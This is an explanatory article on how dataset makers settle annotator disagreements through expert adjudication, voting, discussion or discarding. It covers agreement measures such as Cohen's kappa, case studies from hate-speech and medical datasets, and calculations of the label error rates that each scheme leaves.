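# Expert adjudication of annotator disagreements in labelled datasets

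## What an adjudicated label is

Adjudication is a further judgement that settles a dataset item's label after its first annotators disagree. Developers use it when building harmful-content classifiers, which are models that decide whether text, images or chatbot exchanges break a content policy. They train and test these models on examples that people have labelled, so a labelling mistake can damage both the model and the measurement of how well it works. Researchers who build medical and linguistic datasets also use adjudication.

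Suppose a platform forbids calls to harass people because of their nationality, ethnicity, religion or refugee status. Under a news story about refugee housing, someone writes: "They've got the second floor now. Somebody should make sure they don't feel at home." Two annotators, people who assign labels to items by following instructions, read the comment without seeing each other's answer (dual annotation). One marks it "violates" because it urges readers to harass the new tenants. The other marks it "allowed" because it names no group and because making someone feel unwelcome could mean only being unfriendly. Because the annotators gave it different labels, the comment is now a disputed item, and it goes to an adjudicator, here a member of the platform's policy team. She reads the news story, concludes that "they" can only mean the refugees, checks the policy on indirect calls to harass,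 and enters "violates". Her decision becomes the gold label, the single label that the dataset treats as correct for training or testing.

If the developers release only gold labels, users cannot tell this comment from one that both annotators condemned at once. A dataset made this way mixes labels that two people agreed on and nobody reviewed with labels that one expert chose in hard cases. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise dataset makers to publish the individual annotations too, so that others can distinguish the two kinds of label.

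An adjudicator can also find out why the annotators differed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, defines adjudication as "the review of initial label disagreement" and lists what such a disagreement may indicate: an annotator who often misses information, a wrongly entered value, or a real difference of opinion. You can't tell from the two labels alone whether the annotator who allowed the comment weighed the policy differently or hadn't read the news story.

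### Voting, discussion and discarding

Many authors use "adjudication" more loosely. Klie and colleagues apply it to any merging of several labels into one, including by voting. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), which presents a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, likewise describes majority voting among its twelve annotators as adjudication. In the narrower sense used here, only the 107 ties were adjudicated, about 2% of some 5,460 labels. A designated adjudicator settled them by applying the guidelines.

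A majority vote gives an item the label that more than half of its annotators chose, and no one has to look at the item again. With two annotators and two possible labels, every disagreement is a tie, so a team that wants to vote has to collect a third label. Suppose a third annotator also misses the news story and marks the invented comment "allowed". The vote is then two to one for "allowed", and the gold label is the opposite of the one the policy specialist chose. An adjudicator may side with a single annotator against the rest, and under some rules may reject every annotator's answer. For example, *EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of events described in documents, lets the expert select a word or phrase that none of the annotators picked.

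In discussion, the annotators settle a disagreement themselves by comparing reasons until one gives way. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of hate-speech datasets, prefer this to voting because a vote leaves the source of the disagreement unexamined. But the final agreement is no longer independent. When two of three annotators agree under the *EVENT5Ws* procedure, the third sees the others' answers and labels the item again, and the item goes to the expert only if they still disagree. Some changed answers will be corrections, but others may be deference to the majority, and the final label does not show which.

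Projects often use these methods in sequence. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, had pairs of annotators discuss their disagreements in two stages and send whatever they could not settle to a senior researcher. In another stage, three workers voted, and the same researcher decided the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) on which all three had given different answers. "Adjudicated" in a dataset's description can thus mean that an expert reviewed every dispute, or only the few that a vote left unresolved.

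Discarding removes the disputed item from the dataset. The invented comment would get no gold label and would not be used to train or test a classifier. Wang and colleagues warn that this loses the difficult and ambiguous cases and may reinforce bias. Discarding also changes the published measure of agreement. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), which presents a dataset that records which side a text takes, drops items with irreconcilable ambiguity, partly to keep hard cases from "artificially lowering" agreement between annotators. The size of that effect depends on how one measures agreement.

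### Cohen's kappa, and what agreement leaves open

The obvious measure, the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, flatters them when one label is much more common than the other. Most posts on most platforms are harmless, and two people who marked nearly everything "allowed" without reading it would agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

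Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Take 100 invented posts:

| | Annotator B: violates | Annotator B: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: violates | 6 | 4 | 10 |
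| Annotator A: allowed | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 6 + 84 = 90 posts, so p_o is 0.90. They would both say "violates" by chance on 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of the posts and "allowed" on 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so p_e is 0.804. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. If each annotator had used the two labels equally often, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

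An adjudicator would see only the ten disputed posts in the table. If the team instead discards half of them (two of the four, three of the six), kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.68 on the remaining 95 posts, although neither annotator has changed an answer. Readers can't easily interpret an agreement figure unless they know whether it was computed before or after discarding.

Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, compares the observed disagreement (D_o) with the disagreement expected by chance (D_e). This lets it apply the same correction for chance to any number of annotators, to items that some annotators skipped, and to labels that form a scale.

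Chance-corrected agreement can be very low when a label is rare, even if annotators agree on most items. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), people read research papers and recorded, among other things, whether each paper reported its annotators' nation of origin. The readers agreed in 88.7% of cases, yet alpha was −0.052, slightly worse than chance. Almost no paper reported this information, so agreement on "no" counted for little and a few disagreements determined the result. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the low alpha to instability from sparse data rather than real disagreement, which seems right. Harmful-content datasets will probably have the same problem with any category of harm that appears only a few times.

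Authors often use fixed thresholds to interpret these numbers. The best known come from Klaus Krippendorff, who treated an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and anything below 0.667 as unreliable. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. In the dataset papers they examined, alpha rarely exceeded 0.8, and most values fell below 0.667.

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labels are correct, because kappa is calculated only from the two annotators' answers. Suppose both annotators were trained on an old version of the policy, written before the platform added refugee status. They would mark the invented comment and every comment like it "allowed", and these shared mistakes would count as agreement. A wrong label on which all of an item's annotators agree is an agreed error, and a procedure that sends only disputed items to the adjudicator leaves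 it in place. High agreement shows that annotators apply some rule consistently. Klie and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for good labels. Finding out how many labels are wrong requires inspecting a sample of the finished dataset. In their survey, only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate found this way, and the average rate was 8.27%.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

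An adjudicator can be right or wrong about a post only if the post has a correct label. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of project on this point. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written policy and set their own opinions aside. A disagreement means that someone misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear, and either problem needs fixing. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own view of each item. Their differences are data about what people believe, which a single gold label would erase.

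Adjudication belongs to the prescriptive kind of annotation. Researchers disagree about whether hate speech has one correct label, but a platform enforcing a policy still has to decide on each post. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives a practical reason for choosing early between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. If annotators work from a loose, descriptive notion of hate, the dataset will include implicit hate, and developers cannot use it to train a model that should flag only explicit attacks on sexual minorities.

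Instructions can greatly affect how much annotators agree. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered that same question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.20 for the personal question, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. The short definition alone therefore did not improve consistency, and a project that gives its annotators only a paragraph on hate speech may be collecting personal opinions when its organisers think they are applying a policy. An adjudicator who then settles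 the disputes has little more to go on than the annotators had. The experiment measured only consistency, not whether the group with detailed guidelines interpreted them as their writers intended.

### How often dataset makers use adjudication

Klie and colleagues used the Papers With Code catalogue to collect 591 papers that introduced text datasets, all from the main computational linguistics conferences and journals. Of these, 314 mentioned human annotation or validation. Klie coded all the papers alone, in repeated passes, so there is no agreement figure for the survey's coding. In roughly 200 papers, the dataset makers had several labels per item to merge. Majority voting was the most common method, used in 68 papers (34%), while 29 (14%) used what Klie and colleagues call manual curation, in which a skilled person inspects items and fixes their labels. This category is broader than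 adjudication of disagreements, because a curator may inspect every item. Another 92 papers (46%) did not make clear how the labels were merged.

The survey also graded each paper's quality management and rated about 30% of the papers subpar. A paper got this grade if it reported no agreement figure, validation, inspection, error rate or other safeguard, and at most merged several labels per item, for example by majority vote. The grade depends on what each paper reported, so some of the 30% may have been more careful than their papers suggest. But Klie and colleagues consider their figures optimistic, because the sample leans towards popular datasets from selective venues.

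In a newer and larger count, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages.

| How the makers settled disagreement | Klie and colleagues: papers | Kunilovskaya and colleagues: tasks | Wang and colleagues: hate-speech datasets |
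|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68 | 336 | 48 |
| Expert or additional annotator | 29 | 91 | 27 |
| Discussion | no separate count | 128 | 8 |
| Discarding disputed items | 29 | no separate count | 9 |
| No method reported | 92 | 2,030 | 31 |

The columns are not exactly comparable. The 2,030 tasks without a stated method include some that needed none, because one person labelled each item or because the researchers averaged the scores. Of the 637 tasks with a stated method, just over half used a majority vote and a fifth used discussion. The 91 tasks in the second row consist of 56 in which an expert decided (9% of the 637) and 35 in which another annotator from the same pool did. These small numbers are uncertain because, on this question, the model matched the human-checked answer in about 80% of test cases, roughly as often as two human readers agreed with each other.

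Makers of hate-speech datasets bring in another person more often, in 27 of 135 cases, or one in five. Wang and colleagues require only that this person come from outside the original pool of annotators, not that they be an expert, so expert adjudication is probably rarer. The published descriptions of another 31 of the datasets give no method for settling disagreements.

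## How dual annotation with expert resolution works

Dual annotation with expert resolution starts with a codebook, a written guide that defines each label and explains how to treat borderline cases. Annotators train on the codebook before they label anything. After they label the items, a rule called the trigger determines which ones go to the expert adjudicator, usually those the annotators disagree on. The developers then merge the adjudicator's decisions with the undisputed labels.

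Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues gave an early and fairly complete account of these steps in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020). In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, they built a dataset of 20,000 English tweets from January to March 2020 to train a classifier that finds prejudice against East Asian people on Twitter. They drew half at random from tweets with hashtags about East Asia and the virus, and the other half from tweets with hashtags hostile to East Asia.

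### The procedure on 20,000 tweets

The codebook has five categories. Hostility covers abuse of an East Asian person, group or state, and Criticism covers negative judgements that stop short of abuse. Counter speech covers challenges to prejudice, Discussion covers talk about prejudice that neither joins in nor opposes it, and everything else is Neutral. Each tweet gets exactly one category, so the codebook ranks them, and a tweet containing both criticism and abuse counts as Hostility. Annotators had trouble telling those two apart. A tweet reporting that the Chinese Communist Party had hidden information was Criticism, but a tweet saying that this was typical of the party could be Hostility.

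All 26 annotators had trained for at least four weeks on an earlier hate-speech project and got one-to-one sessions for the new one. They saw neutral placeholders instead of the hashtags, so that a hostile hashtag alone would not lead them to call a tweet prejudiced. Some recent projects add an entrance test. Trainees for *SafeTutors* studied three worked examples for each type of risk (one safe, one unsafe, one borderline), labelled a pilot batch and discussed their disagreements. They had to match at least 80% of the known answers before they could start. Of 33 crowd workers who took the qualification test, 24 passed.

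Two annotators then labelled each tweet, which produced 40,000 labels. Pairs agreed on 78% of their tweets on average, ranging from 67% to 84%. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 for Neutral and only 0.27 for Criticism. Some projects with two annotators don't collect two labels for every item. In the second stage of *SafeTutors*, a second expert labelled only a 30% sample. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two people judged whether chatbot responses were safe, but only 45 of the 194 responses in the calibration round got labels from both. An item with one label can't be in dispute, so it never goes to an adjudicator when disagreement is the trigger.

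For Vidgen and colleagues the trigger was a difference in the main category, and it sent 4,478 tweets (22%) to an expert. Annotators had also flagged the tweets they considered hostile for threats, dehumanising language and personal abuse, but a difference over these flags did not count as a dispute. Among the tweets that both annotators called hostile, 99 got two flags for threats and 251 got only one. Nobody settled those 251, so anyone who wants to train a classifier for threats has to decide what to do with them. (A trigger need not depend on the annotators at all: for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a dataset of mental-health crises, a psychologist reviewed test items where the human labels differed from two models' outputs.)

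Two final-year doctoral students who studied extreme political behaviour acted as adjudicators. They had three months' experience of labelling hate speech and had developed the codebook. For each disputed tweet, one of them read the text and both annotators' labels, then chose the final category, which could be one that neither annotator had picked.

The final dataset combines these 4,478 decisions with 15,522 labels on which the annotators agreed. The overall figure of 22% understates how much the experts shaped the category that matters most. From the counts that Vidgen and colleagues give for the extra flags, one can work out where the Hostility labels came from:

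| Origin of the Hostility label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators chose Hostility | 2,339 | 60% |
| One annotator chose it and the expert agreed | 1,454 | 37% |
| Neither annotator chose it, but the expert did | 105 | 3% |

So two in five Hostility labels rest on a single expert's decision. For Neutral it is about one in ten.

Vidgen and colleagues published all 40,000 original labels and the 20,000 final ones. A user can compare the two files to find every disputed tweet and see which annotators the expert overruled.

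### Which way the experts moved the labels

Annotators had given the disputed tweets 8,956 labels, of which 34% were Neutral, compared with 29% of the experts' decisions. Hostility rose from 31.6% of the annotators' labels to 35% of the experts' decisions, and the shares of the other three categories hardly changed. If the experts had sided with one annotator or the other at random, the shares would have stayed about the same. Instead, they leaned slightly towards finding prejudice, labelling roughly 150 more tweets as hostile than they would have by choosing at random.

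The reason they leaned that way is less clear. The annotators may have overlooked veiled hostility that people with more experience recognised. The experts may also have drawn the line lower than the codebook's wording suggests, which they could easily do without noticing because they had developed it themselves. Someone who had not worked on the codebook would have to relabel a sample of the disputed tweets to distinguish between these explanations.

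The finished labels still contained mistakes. Vidgen and colleagues reviewed 340 tweets on which their best classifier disagreed with the gold label, and thought the classifier was right about 58. They do not report how many of those 58 gold labels an expert had decided.

### Showing the adjudicator the earlier labels

An adjudicator who sees both labels knows straight away what the dispute is about. She learns more if she can also see the annotators' reasons. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered 500 questions about the records of 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. When the two answers differed, a senior haematologist saw them side by side, together with any documents the oncologists had selected as evidence and any comments they had written. Having this material saves the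 adjudicator time and can prevent errors. In the invented example of the comment about refugee housing, if the annotator who chose "violates" had added a note about the news story, the adjudicator would almost certainly have noticed the fact that decides the case.

The drawback of showing the expert the annotators' labels is that she may choose the more plausible of the two instead of working out her own answer. She may also defer to an annotator whose work she knows, which the developers can prevent by hiding the names. Once she has seen the labels, her decision is no longer an independent check on them. Neither Vidgen and colleagues nor Moll and colleagues report having experts decide a sample of disputes without seeing the labels, so it is unknown how much the labels influenced the experts' decisions in their data.

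Hiding the annotators' labels does not fully blind the adjudicator when there are only two possible labels. If she knows that an item is in dispute, she also knows that one annotator chose each label. To blind her, the developers would have to mix disputed items with agreed ones and pay her to label both. A cheaper compromise is to make her enter a provisional label before the software reveals the annotators' labels.

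### Allowing a third answer

In 347 of the 4,478 disputed tweets (7.7%), the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked. Most often, one annotator had chosen Hostility and the other Neutral, and the expert decided on Criticism. If she had been limited to the annotators' two labels, she would have had to enter one she thought wrong. A third annotator's vote would not have produced her label either, because if that annotator had also chosen Criticism, all three labels would have differed and none would have had a majority.

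Vidgen and colleagues take the 347 tweets as evidence that even well-trained annotators make inappropriate decisions on ambiguous content, and that such content needs an expert. But when one annotator chose Hostility and the other chose Neutral, the expert may have settled on Criticism as a compromise because it lies between the two. The experts saw the annotators' labels before choosing their own, so the data can't show how often this happened.

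The record also has gaps when the expert chooses a label that neither annotator gave. Annotators filled in the flags for threats and dehumanising language only if they had called the tweet hostile. The 105 tweets that only an expert called hostile therefore have no flags, and another 1,454 have flags from only one person. An adjudicator who changes the category should also fill in the fields that depend on it.

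Where there are more than two categories, it seems right to let the expert give a third answer, a label neither annotator chose, as Moll and colleagues did. But a label that only the expert supports is weaker than one an annotator also reached independently, so developers could reasonably ask a second expert to confirm the third answer.

### Letting the annotators talk first

Many disagreements are careless mistakes, and the quickest way to find these is to ask the two annotators. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which tests how well models can enforce the platform's rules. As in *SafeTutors*, the annotators discussed their disagreements first. Two annotators disagreed on 31 of the first 1,000 posts, which were a random sample. They resolved 21 of these through discussion and left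 the other 10 to a third annotator.

Discussion resolved a smaller share of disagreements in *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu, 2026). Two specialists classified the gum disease of 105 patients and differed on 12. They agreed on 5 of these after discussion and passed the other 7 to a third specialist. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, the two annotators settled every disagreement themselves. Such a result may mean that the cases were easy or that one annotator tended to give way.

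Discussion suits small teams. Twenty-six annotators can form 325 pairs, and if each pair draws its own line between Hostility and Criticism, the dataset will reflect many different interpretations of the codebook. Two adjudicators who see all the disputes are more likely to apply the same line throughout. Majumdar and colleagues changed their method partway, which looks like a sensible compromise. The annotators discussed their disagreements while the rules were still taking shape, then sent all 283 disputes from the remaining posts directly to the third annotator.

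When harmful posts are rare, the way a team settles a few dozen disagreements can noticeably change how many posts it labels "unsafe". Annotators disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts, and only 27 ended up with an "unsafe" label.

### Who counts as an expert

Project teams choose quite different people to resolve disagreements. The adjudicators of the East Asian prejudice dataset knew the codebook best. The haematologist in the myeloma study was senior to the annotators. In the dental study, the third specialist had 12 years' experience, while the first two had 7 and 8. Majumdar and colleagues' third annotator was a co-author, like the first two, and they claim no special expertise for this person. If an item has only two possible labels, adding such an annotator amounts to a majority vote of three, with the third vote cast only when the first two disagree.

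For harmful content, knowledge of the policy probably matters most, since the adjudicator has to decide whether a post breaks it. That favours using the people who wrote the codebook as adjudicators. But they may settle disputes by rules they had in mind and never wrote down, which neither annotators nor later users of the dataset can learn from the codebook.

Labelling some content also requires subject knowledge, which does not carry over from one field to another. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a test set for models that screen chatbot conversations about finance, medicine and law. Several language models voted on the labels, and domain experts then verified only the financial part because resources were limited. The paper cites high agreement on that part as grounds for trusting the medical and legal labels too. But a finance specialist's approval is poor evidence that the same method correctly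 labels a dangerous answer about drug doses.

A team can also settle disagreements by seniority alone. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail, a program that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and blocks or amends unsafe ones. Part of the test required correct labels for 94 user messages. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology independently recorded what kind of crisis each message showed, if any, how severe it was, and which safety rules applied to the reply. They agreed fully on 41 messages. For another 52, they used the more experienced trainee's label, as both had agreed to do beforehand. They resolved the last one in a meeting.

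The rule takes little work to apply and leaves no room for negotiation. However, it is not adjudication in the strict sense, because nobody re-examines the disputed messages. The reference label is also the senior trainee's label on the 41 agreed messages, so the reference set reproduces that trainee's answers on 93 of the 94 messages. The second trainee's labels show how much two clinicians differ, but they don't correct any errors.

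Lyu and colleagues reran their analysis with the overruled labels. The number of messages that counted as a crisis rose from 18 to 26, and the rate at which a competing language model overlooked a missing crisis hotline fell from 2 in 13 to 1 in 18. None of the study's comparisons changed direction, but with so few cases the miss rate depends heavily on whose label one uses. Any project that keeps its overruled labels can run the same check.

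### What the adjudicator can look at

In the myeloma study, the adjudicator used the same patient records as the annotators and ignored everything after the same cut-off date, so the answers the annotators agreed on and those the adjudicator decided were based on the same evidence.

The dental study departed from this for data protection reasons. The two original specialists had full charts and X-rays, but the third worked at another institution and could see only written summaries, so the specialist with the least information decided the seven hardest cases. Kızıltoprak and colleagues disclosed this and repeated their analysis without those cases, which changed little. They were using the labels to test three chatbots, all of which agreed with the third specialist on all seven cases. The chatbots had read the same summaries as the specialist, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

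With harmful content, the opposite is more likely. The adjudicator opens the thread, checks the news story and learns things the annotators never saw. Her decision may well be closer to the truth, but it creates two problems. Other comments whose meaning depended on their thread will have passed as agreed, because nobody opened the thread for them. And if the classifier will receive only the comment's text, training on a label based on the news story will make it flag words that are harmless elsewhere.

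Developers can avoid both problems by deciding in advance what context counts and giving it to everyone. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* for about 200,000 Bangla comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. They labelled sentiment, not harm, but also used two annotators per comment and had senior validators resolve disputes. Annotators used the post each comment appeared under as context, and the dataset includes that post. Adding the post to the input improved trained classifiers' performance by 7 to 11 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues were also consistent, but had every post judged alone, without replies or links.

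It is unclear whether the experts who reviewed the East Asian prejudice dataset saw the same text as the annotators. The annotators saw placeholders for the hashtags, while the experts, according to Vidgen and colleagues, reviewed "the original tweet". If that means the tweet with its real hashtags, some of the shift towards Hostility could come from hashtags the annotators couldn't see.

### When the adjudicator is unsure

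Disputes reach the adjudicator because they are hard, and sometimes she can't settle them either. Vidgen and colleagues don't describe a way for their experts to abstain, so every tweet has a label and nobody can tell which decisions were guesses.

Moll and colleagues let everyone abstain. If one oncologist answered and the other abstained, the haematologist checked the answer against the record before accepting it. If both oncologists abstained, which happened 29 times, the question was dropped without going to the haematologist. The haematologist abstained on two more, bringing the exclusions to 31 (6.2%). All 200 questions that needed only a single record stayed in, but about one in ten of the harder questions were dropped, so a system tested on the remaining questions gets an easier set than the doctors did.

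*SafeTutors* sent a model's response to a third reviewer when two doctoral students both marked it "unsure", whereas the myeloma study did not review an item further after two abstentions. In the crowd stage of *SafeTutors*, three workers judged whether each item matched its assigned risk, choosing "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure". All three gave different answers on 4.2% of items, so each of these items must have had one "unsure" vote. The senior researcher made the final decision on them.

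A dataset can keep an item and mark it as doubtful, whereas a platform has to make a decision about a live post. When two stages of *SafeTutors* gave conflicting results for 57 items, the senior researcher removed 21 as faulty and kept the other 36, flagged as fitting more than one category. Lyu and colleagues resolved a disagreement about one message in a meeting and reported the message under both labels. A codebook can also set a default for doubtful items. In *CRADLE Bench*, annotators assigned a crisis label only if the post contained clear signs of a crisis. A default makes doubtful decisions consistent, but it also pushes them all in the same direction. For suicide risk, many people would want annotators to assign the label when in doubt.

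### Feeding decisions back into the codebook

If an adjudicator repeatedly settles the same question, the codebook is missing a rule. Several disputes can come from only a few such gaps, as in the pilot by Lyu and colleagues. Two trainees judged whether the chatbot's reply to each of 19 messages had to include a crisis hotline. They disagreed on four, all because of two definitions that the rules had left open. One of the trainees later settled both definitions in writing. Over the whole project, written decisions like these added one condition to the safety rules and removed another element.

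To find such gaps, adjudicators have to record why the annotators differed. The haematologist in the myeloma study sorted the 143 adjudicated answers by type of disagreement:

| Type of disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Both answers meant the same | 56 |
| An error or omission with no effect on treatment | 52 |
| A difference that could change treatment | 12 |
| Unclear question or evidence | 10 |
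| One oncologist had abstained | 8 |
| Both correct, but one more detailed | 5 |

A stricter answer format might have prevented the 56 disagreements where the answers were equivalent and the 5 where they differed only in detail, without taking any expert's time. The 10 unclear cases may need better questions. Only the 12 serious differences clearly needed a senior specialist.

However, when the codebook changes partway through, labels from before and after the change follow different rules. Majumdar and colleagues refined their guidelines after discussing the 31 disputes in the random sample, then applied the new version to the remaining posts. They don't mention rechecking the random posts on which the annotators had already agreed. They did limit the problem by settling most of the rules in a 100-post pilot before the main work began. Disputes became more frequent after the refinement,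 but the later posts included far more harmful and borderline content, so the dispute rates aren't a fair test of whether the refinement helped.

The safest course is to make most codebook changes during the pilot and to record the date of any later change. The developers can then find earlier items that the new rule affects, including those both annotators agreed on, and have them relabelled.

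## The error rates of adjudication and majority voting, calculated

For a yes/no label, one can calculate how many mistakes adjudication leaves and compare the result with majority voting. The simplest calculation assumes that every item has a correct label, that all annotators are wrong equally often, and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. Annotators who share a codebook and a training course probably violate the independence assumption, and the results change a lot without it.

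### An adjudicator compared with a third vote

Let e be the probability that an annotator mislabels an item, and a the probability that the adjudicator mislabels a disputed one. Both annotators err on an item with probability e². They then agree on the wrong label, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and nobody reviews it. Exactly one of them errs with probability 2e(1 − e). That item goes to the adjudicator, who gets it wrong with probability a. The error rate of the finished labels is therefore:

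error with adjudication = e² + 2e(1 − e)a

A majority of three is wrong when two or three annotators err:

error with three votes = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = e²(3 − 2e)

If a equals e, the adjudication formula becomes e² + 2e²(1 − e), which simplifies to e²(3 − 2e), the error rate of majority voting. An adjudicator who is only as accurate as the annotators therefore saves the team some third votes but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

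This comparison holds even if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Under either scheme, the label is wrong if the first two annotators are both wrong, and if they disagree, a third person decides. Adjudication therefore beats a three-way vote exactly when the adjudicator is right on disputed items more often than a third annotator would be, and her accuracy on other items doesn't matter. A team that tests her on a random sample of posts will probably underestimate a, since disputed posts tend to be harder.

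Suppose each annotator is wrong on 15% of items and the adjudicator is wrong on 5% of disputes. The annotators then disagree on 25.5% of items, a little more than the 22% that Vidgen and colleagues sent to their experts.

| Scheme (independent errors) | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 15% |
| Three votes | 6.1% |
| Two annotators and an adjudicator | 3.5% |
| Five votes | 2.7% |
| Two annotators and a perfect adjudicator | 2.25% |
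| Seven votes | 1.2% |

Adjudication leaves clearly fewer errors than a third vote but more than five votes. To match five votes, the adjudicator could be wrong on no more than 1.6% of disputes. Even a perfect adjudicator would leave the errors on which both annotators agree, which affect 2.25% of all labels and account for almost two-thirds of the 3.5% total error rate. Better training for the annotators can therefore reduce errors more than a better adjudicator can. Cutting the annotators' error rate from 15% to 10% would lower the total to 1.9% with the same adjudicator.

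With more than two labels, the e² term is an upper limit, because two mistaken annotators may pick different wrong labels, and the item then goes to the adjudicator.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

The table seems to favour collecting more votes, in line with a general result the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's error falls towards zero as the group grows. Keeping annotators from seeing each other's answers does not make them independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another still make correlated mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or concepts. Annotators read the same codebook and the same text. In the invented comment about refugee housing, anyone who hasn't seen the news story is likely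 to miss who "they" are.

Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, built this into a model of breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists read each X-ray. The probability that a radiologist flags an image depends on the sum of two numbers, one for the radiologist's tendency to flag and one for the image, which is the same for every reader. A healthy breast that looks suspicious therefore raises the chance of a false alarm from both radiologists. Similarly, a harmless post that quotes many slurs could make two annotators more likely to flag it wrongly.

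Some annotation projects still multiply error rates as if errors were independent. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a scheme for historical documents in which two systems, each combining language models with human reviewers, label every entry and an expert resolves conflicts. It bounds the error of the final labels by the product of the two systems' error rates. This bound is the e² term alone, so it also leaves out the expert's own mistakes. The two systems may share human reviewers, which would make independence harder to defend.

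To see what shared mistakes cost, let ρ be the correlation between two annotators' errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one reveals nothing about the other and 1 if they always err on the same items. The formulas become:

both wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

disputed = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

With e = 0.15 and ρ = 0.3, both annotators are wrong on 6.1% of items, compared with 2.25% if their errors were independent. When one annotator mislabels an item, the chance that the other does too is about 40% instead of 15%. Disputes fall to 17.9% of items, and the adjudicator gets 5% of those wrong. The total error is 7.0%, twice the figure for independent errors, and a perfect adjudicator would lower it only to 6.1%.

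The published agreement figures would improve even though the number of wrong labels would double. The annotators would agree on 82% of items instead of 74.5%. If the two labels are equally common, Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.64, so a team that looked only at kappa would prefer the worse dataset.

How much extra votes help depends on why annotators' errors are correlated. Two invented datasets illustrate this, both with an overall error rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.3 between annotators' errors. In the outdated-codebook dataset, everyone mislabels the same 5% of items because the codebook lacks a rule, and each annotator independently mislabels 10.5% of the rest. In the misleading-posts dataset, 16% of items are deceptive, and each annotator has a 60% chance of mislabelling a deceptive item and a 6.5% chance of mislabelling any other.

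| Scheme | Independent errors | Outdated codebook | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators and an adjudicator | 3.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Three votes | 6.1% | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| Five votes | 2.7% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| Unlimited votes | 0% | 5.0% | 15.9% |

With an outdated codebook, adding votes removes the independent mistakes until the error rate levels off at 5%. With misleading posts, unlimited votes give a higher error rate than a single annotator, because if each person has a 60% chance of being wrong about a post, a large enough crowd is almost certain to be wrong about it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as votes are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. However, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority's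 error rate is never more than twice the average voter's, because at least half the votes on an item must be wrong for the majority to be wrong.

The adjudicator does better on the misleading posts only because the table still uses a 5% error rate for her on disputes. More than two-fifths of those disputes concern the misleading posts, so to be wrong so rarely she must recognise something that most annotators miss. If she had the same text and the same understanding as the annotators, she would share their mistakes and add no more than a third annotator would.

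### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Statisticians often convert a correlation ρ into an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of people or models voting. At ρ = 0.3, three votes are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, five are equivalent to 2.3, and no panel is equivalent to more than 3.3. The effective number measures how much the vote shares would vary by chance, so it doesn't determine the error rate. The outdated-codebook and misleading-posts datasets have the same effective number of votes but very different error rates.

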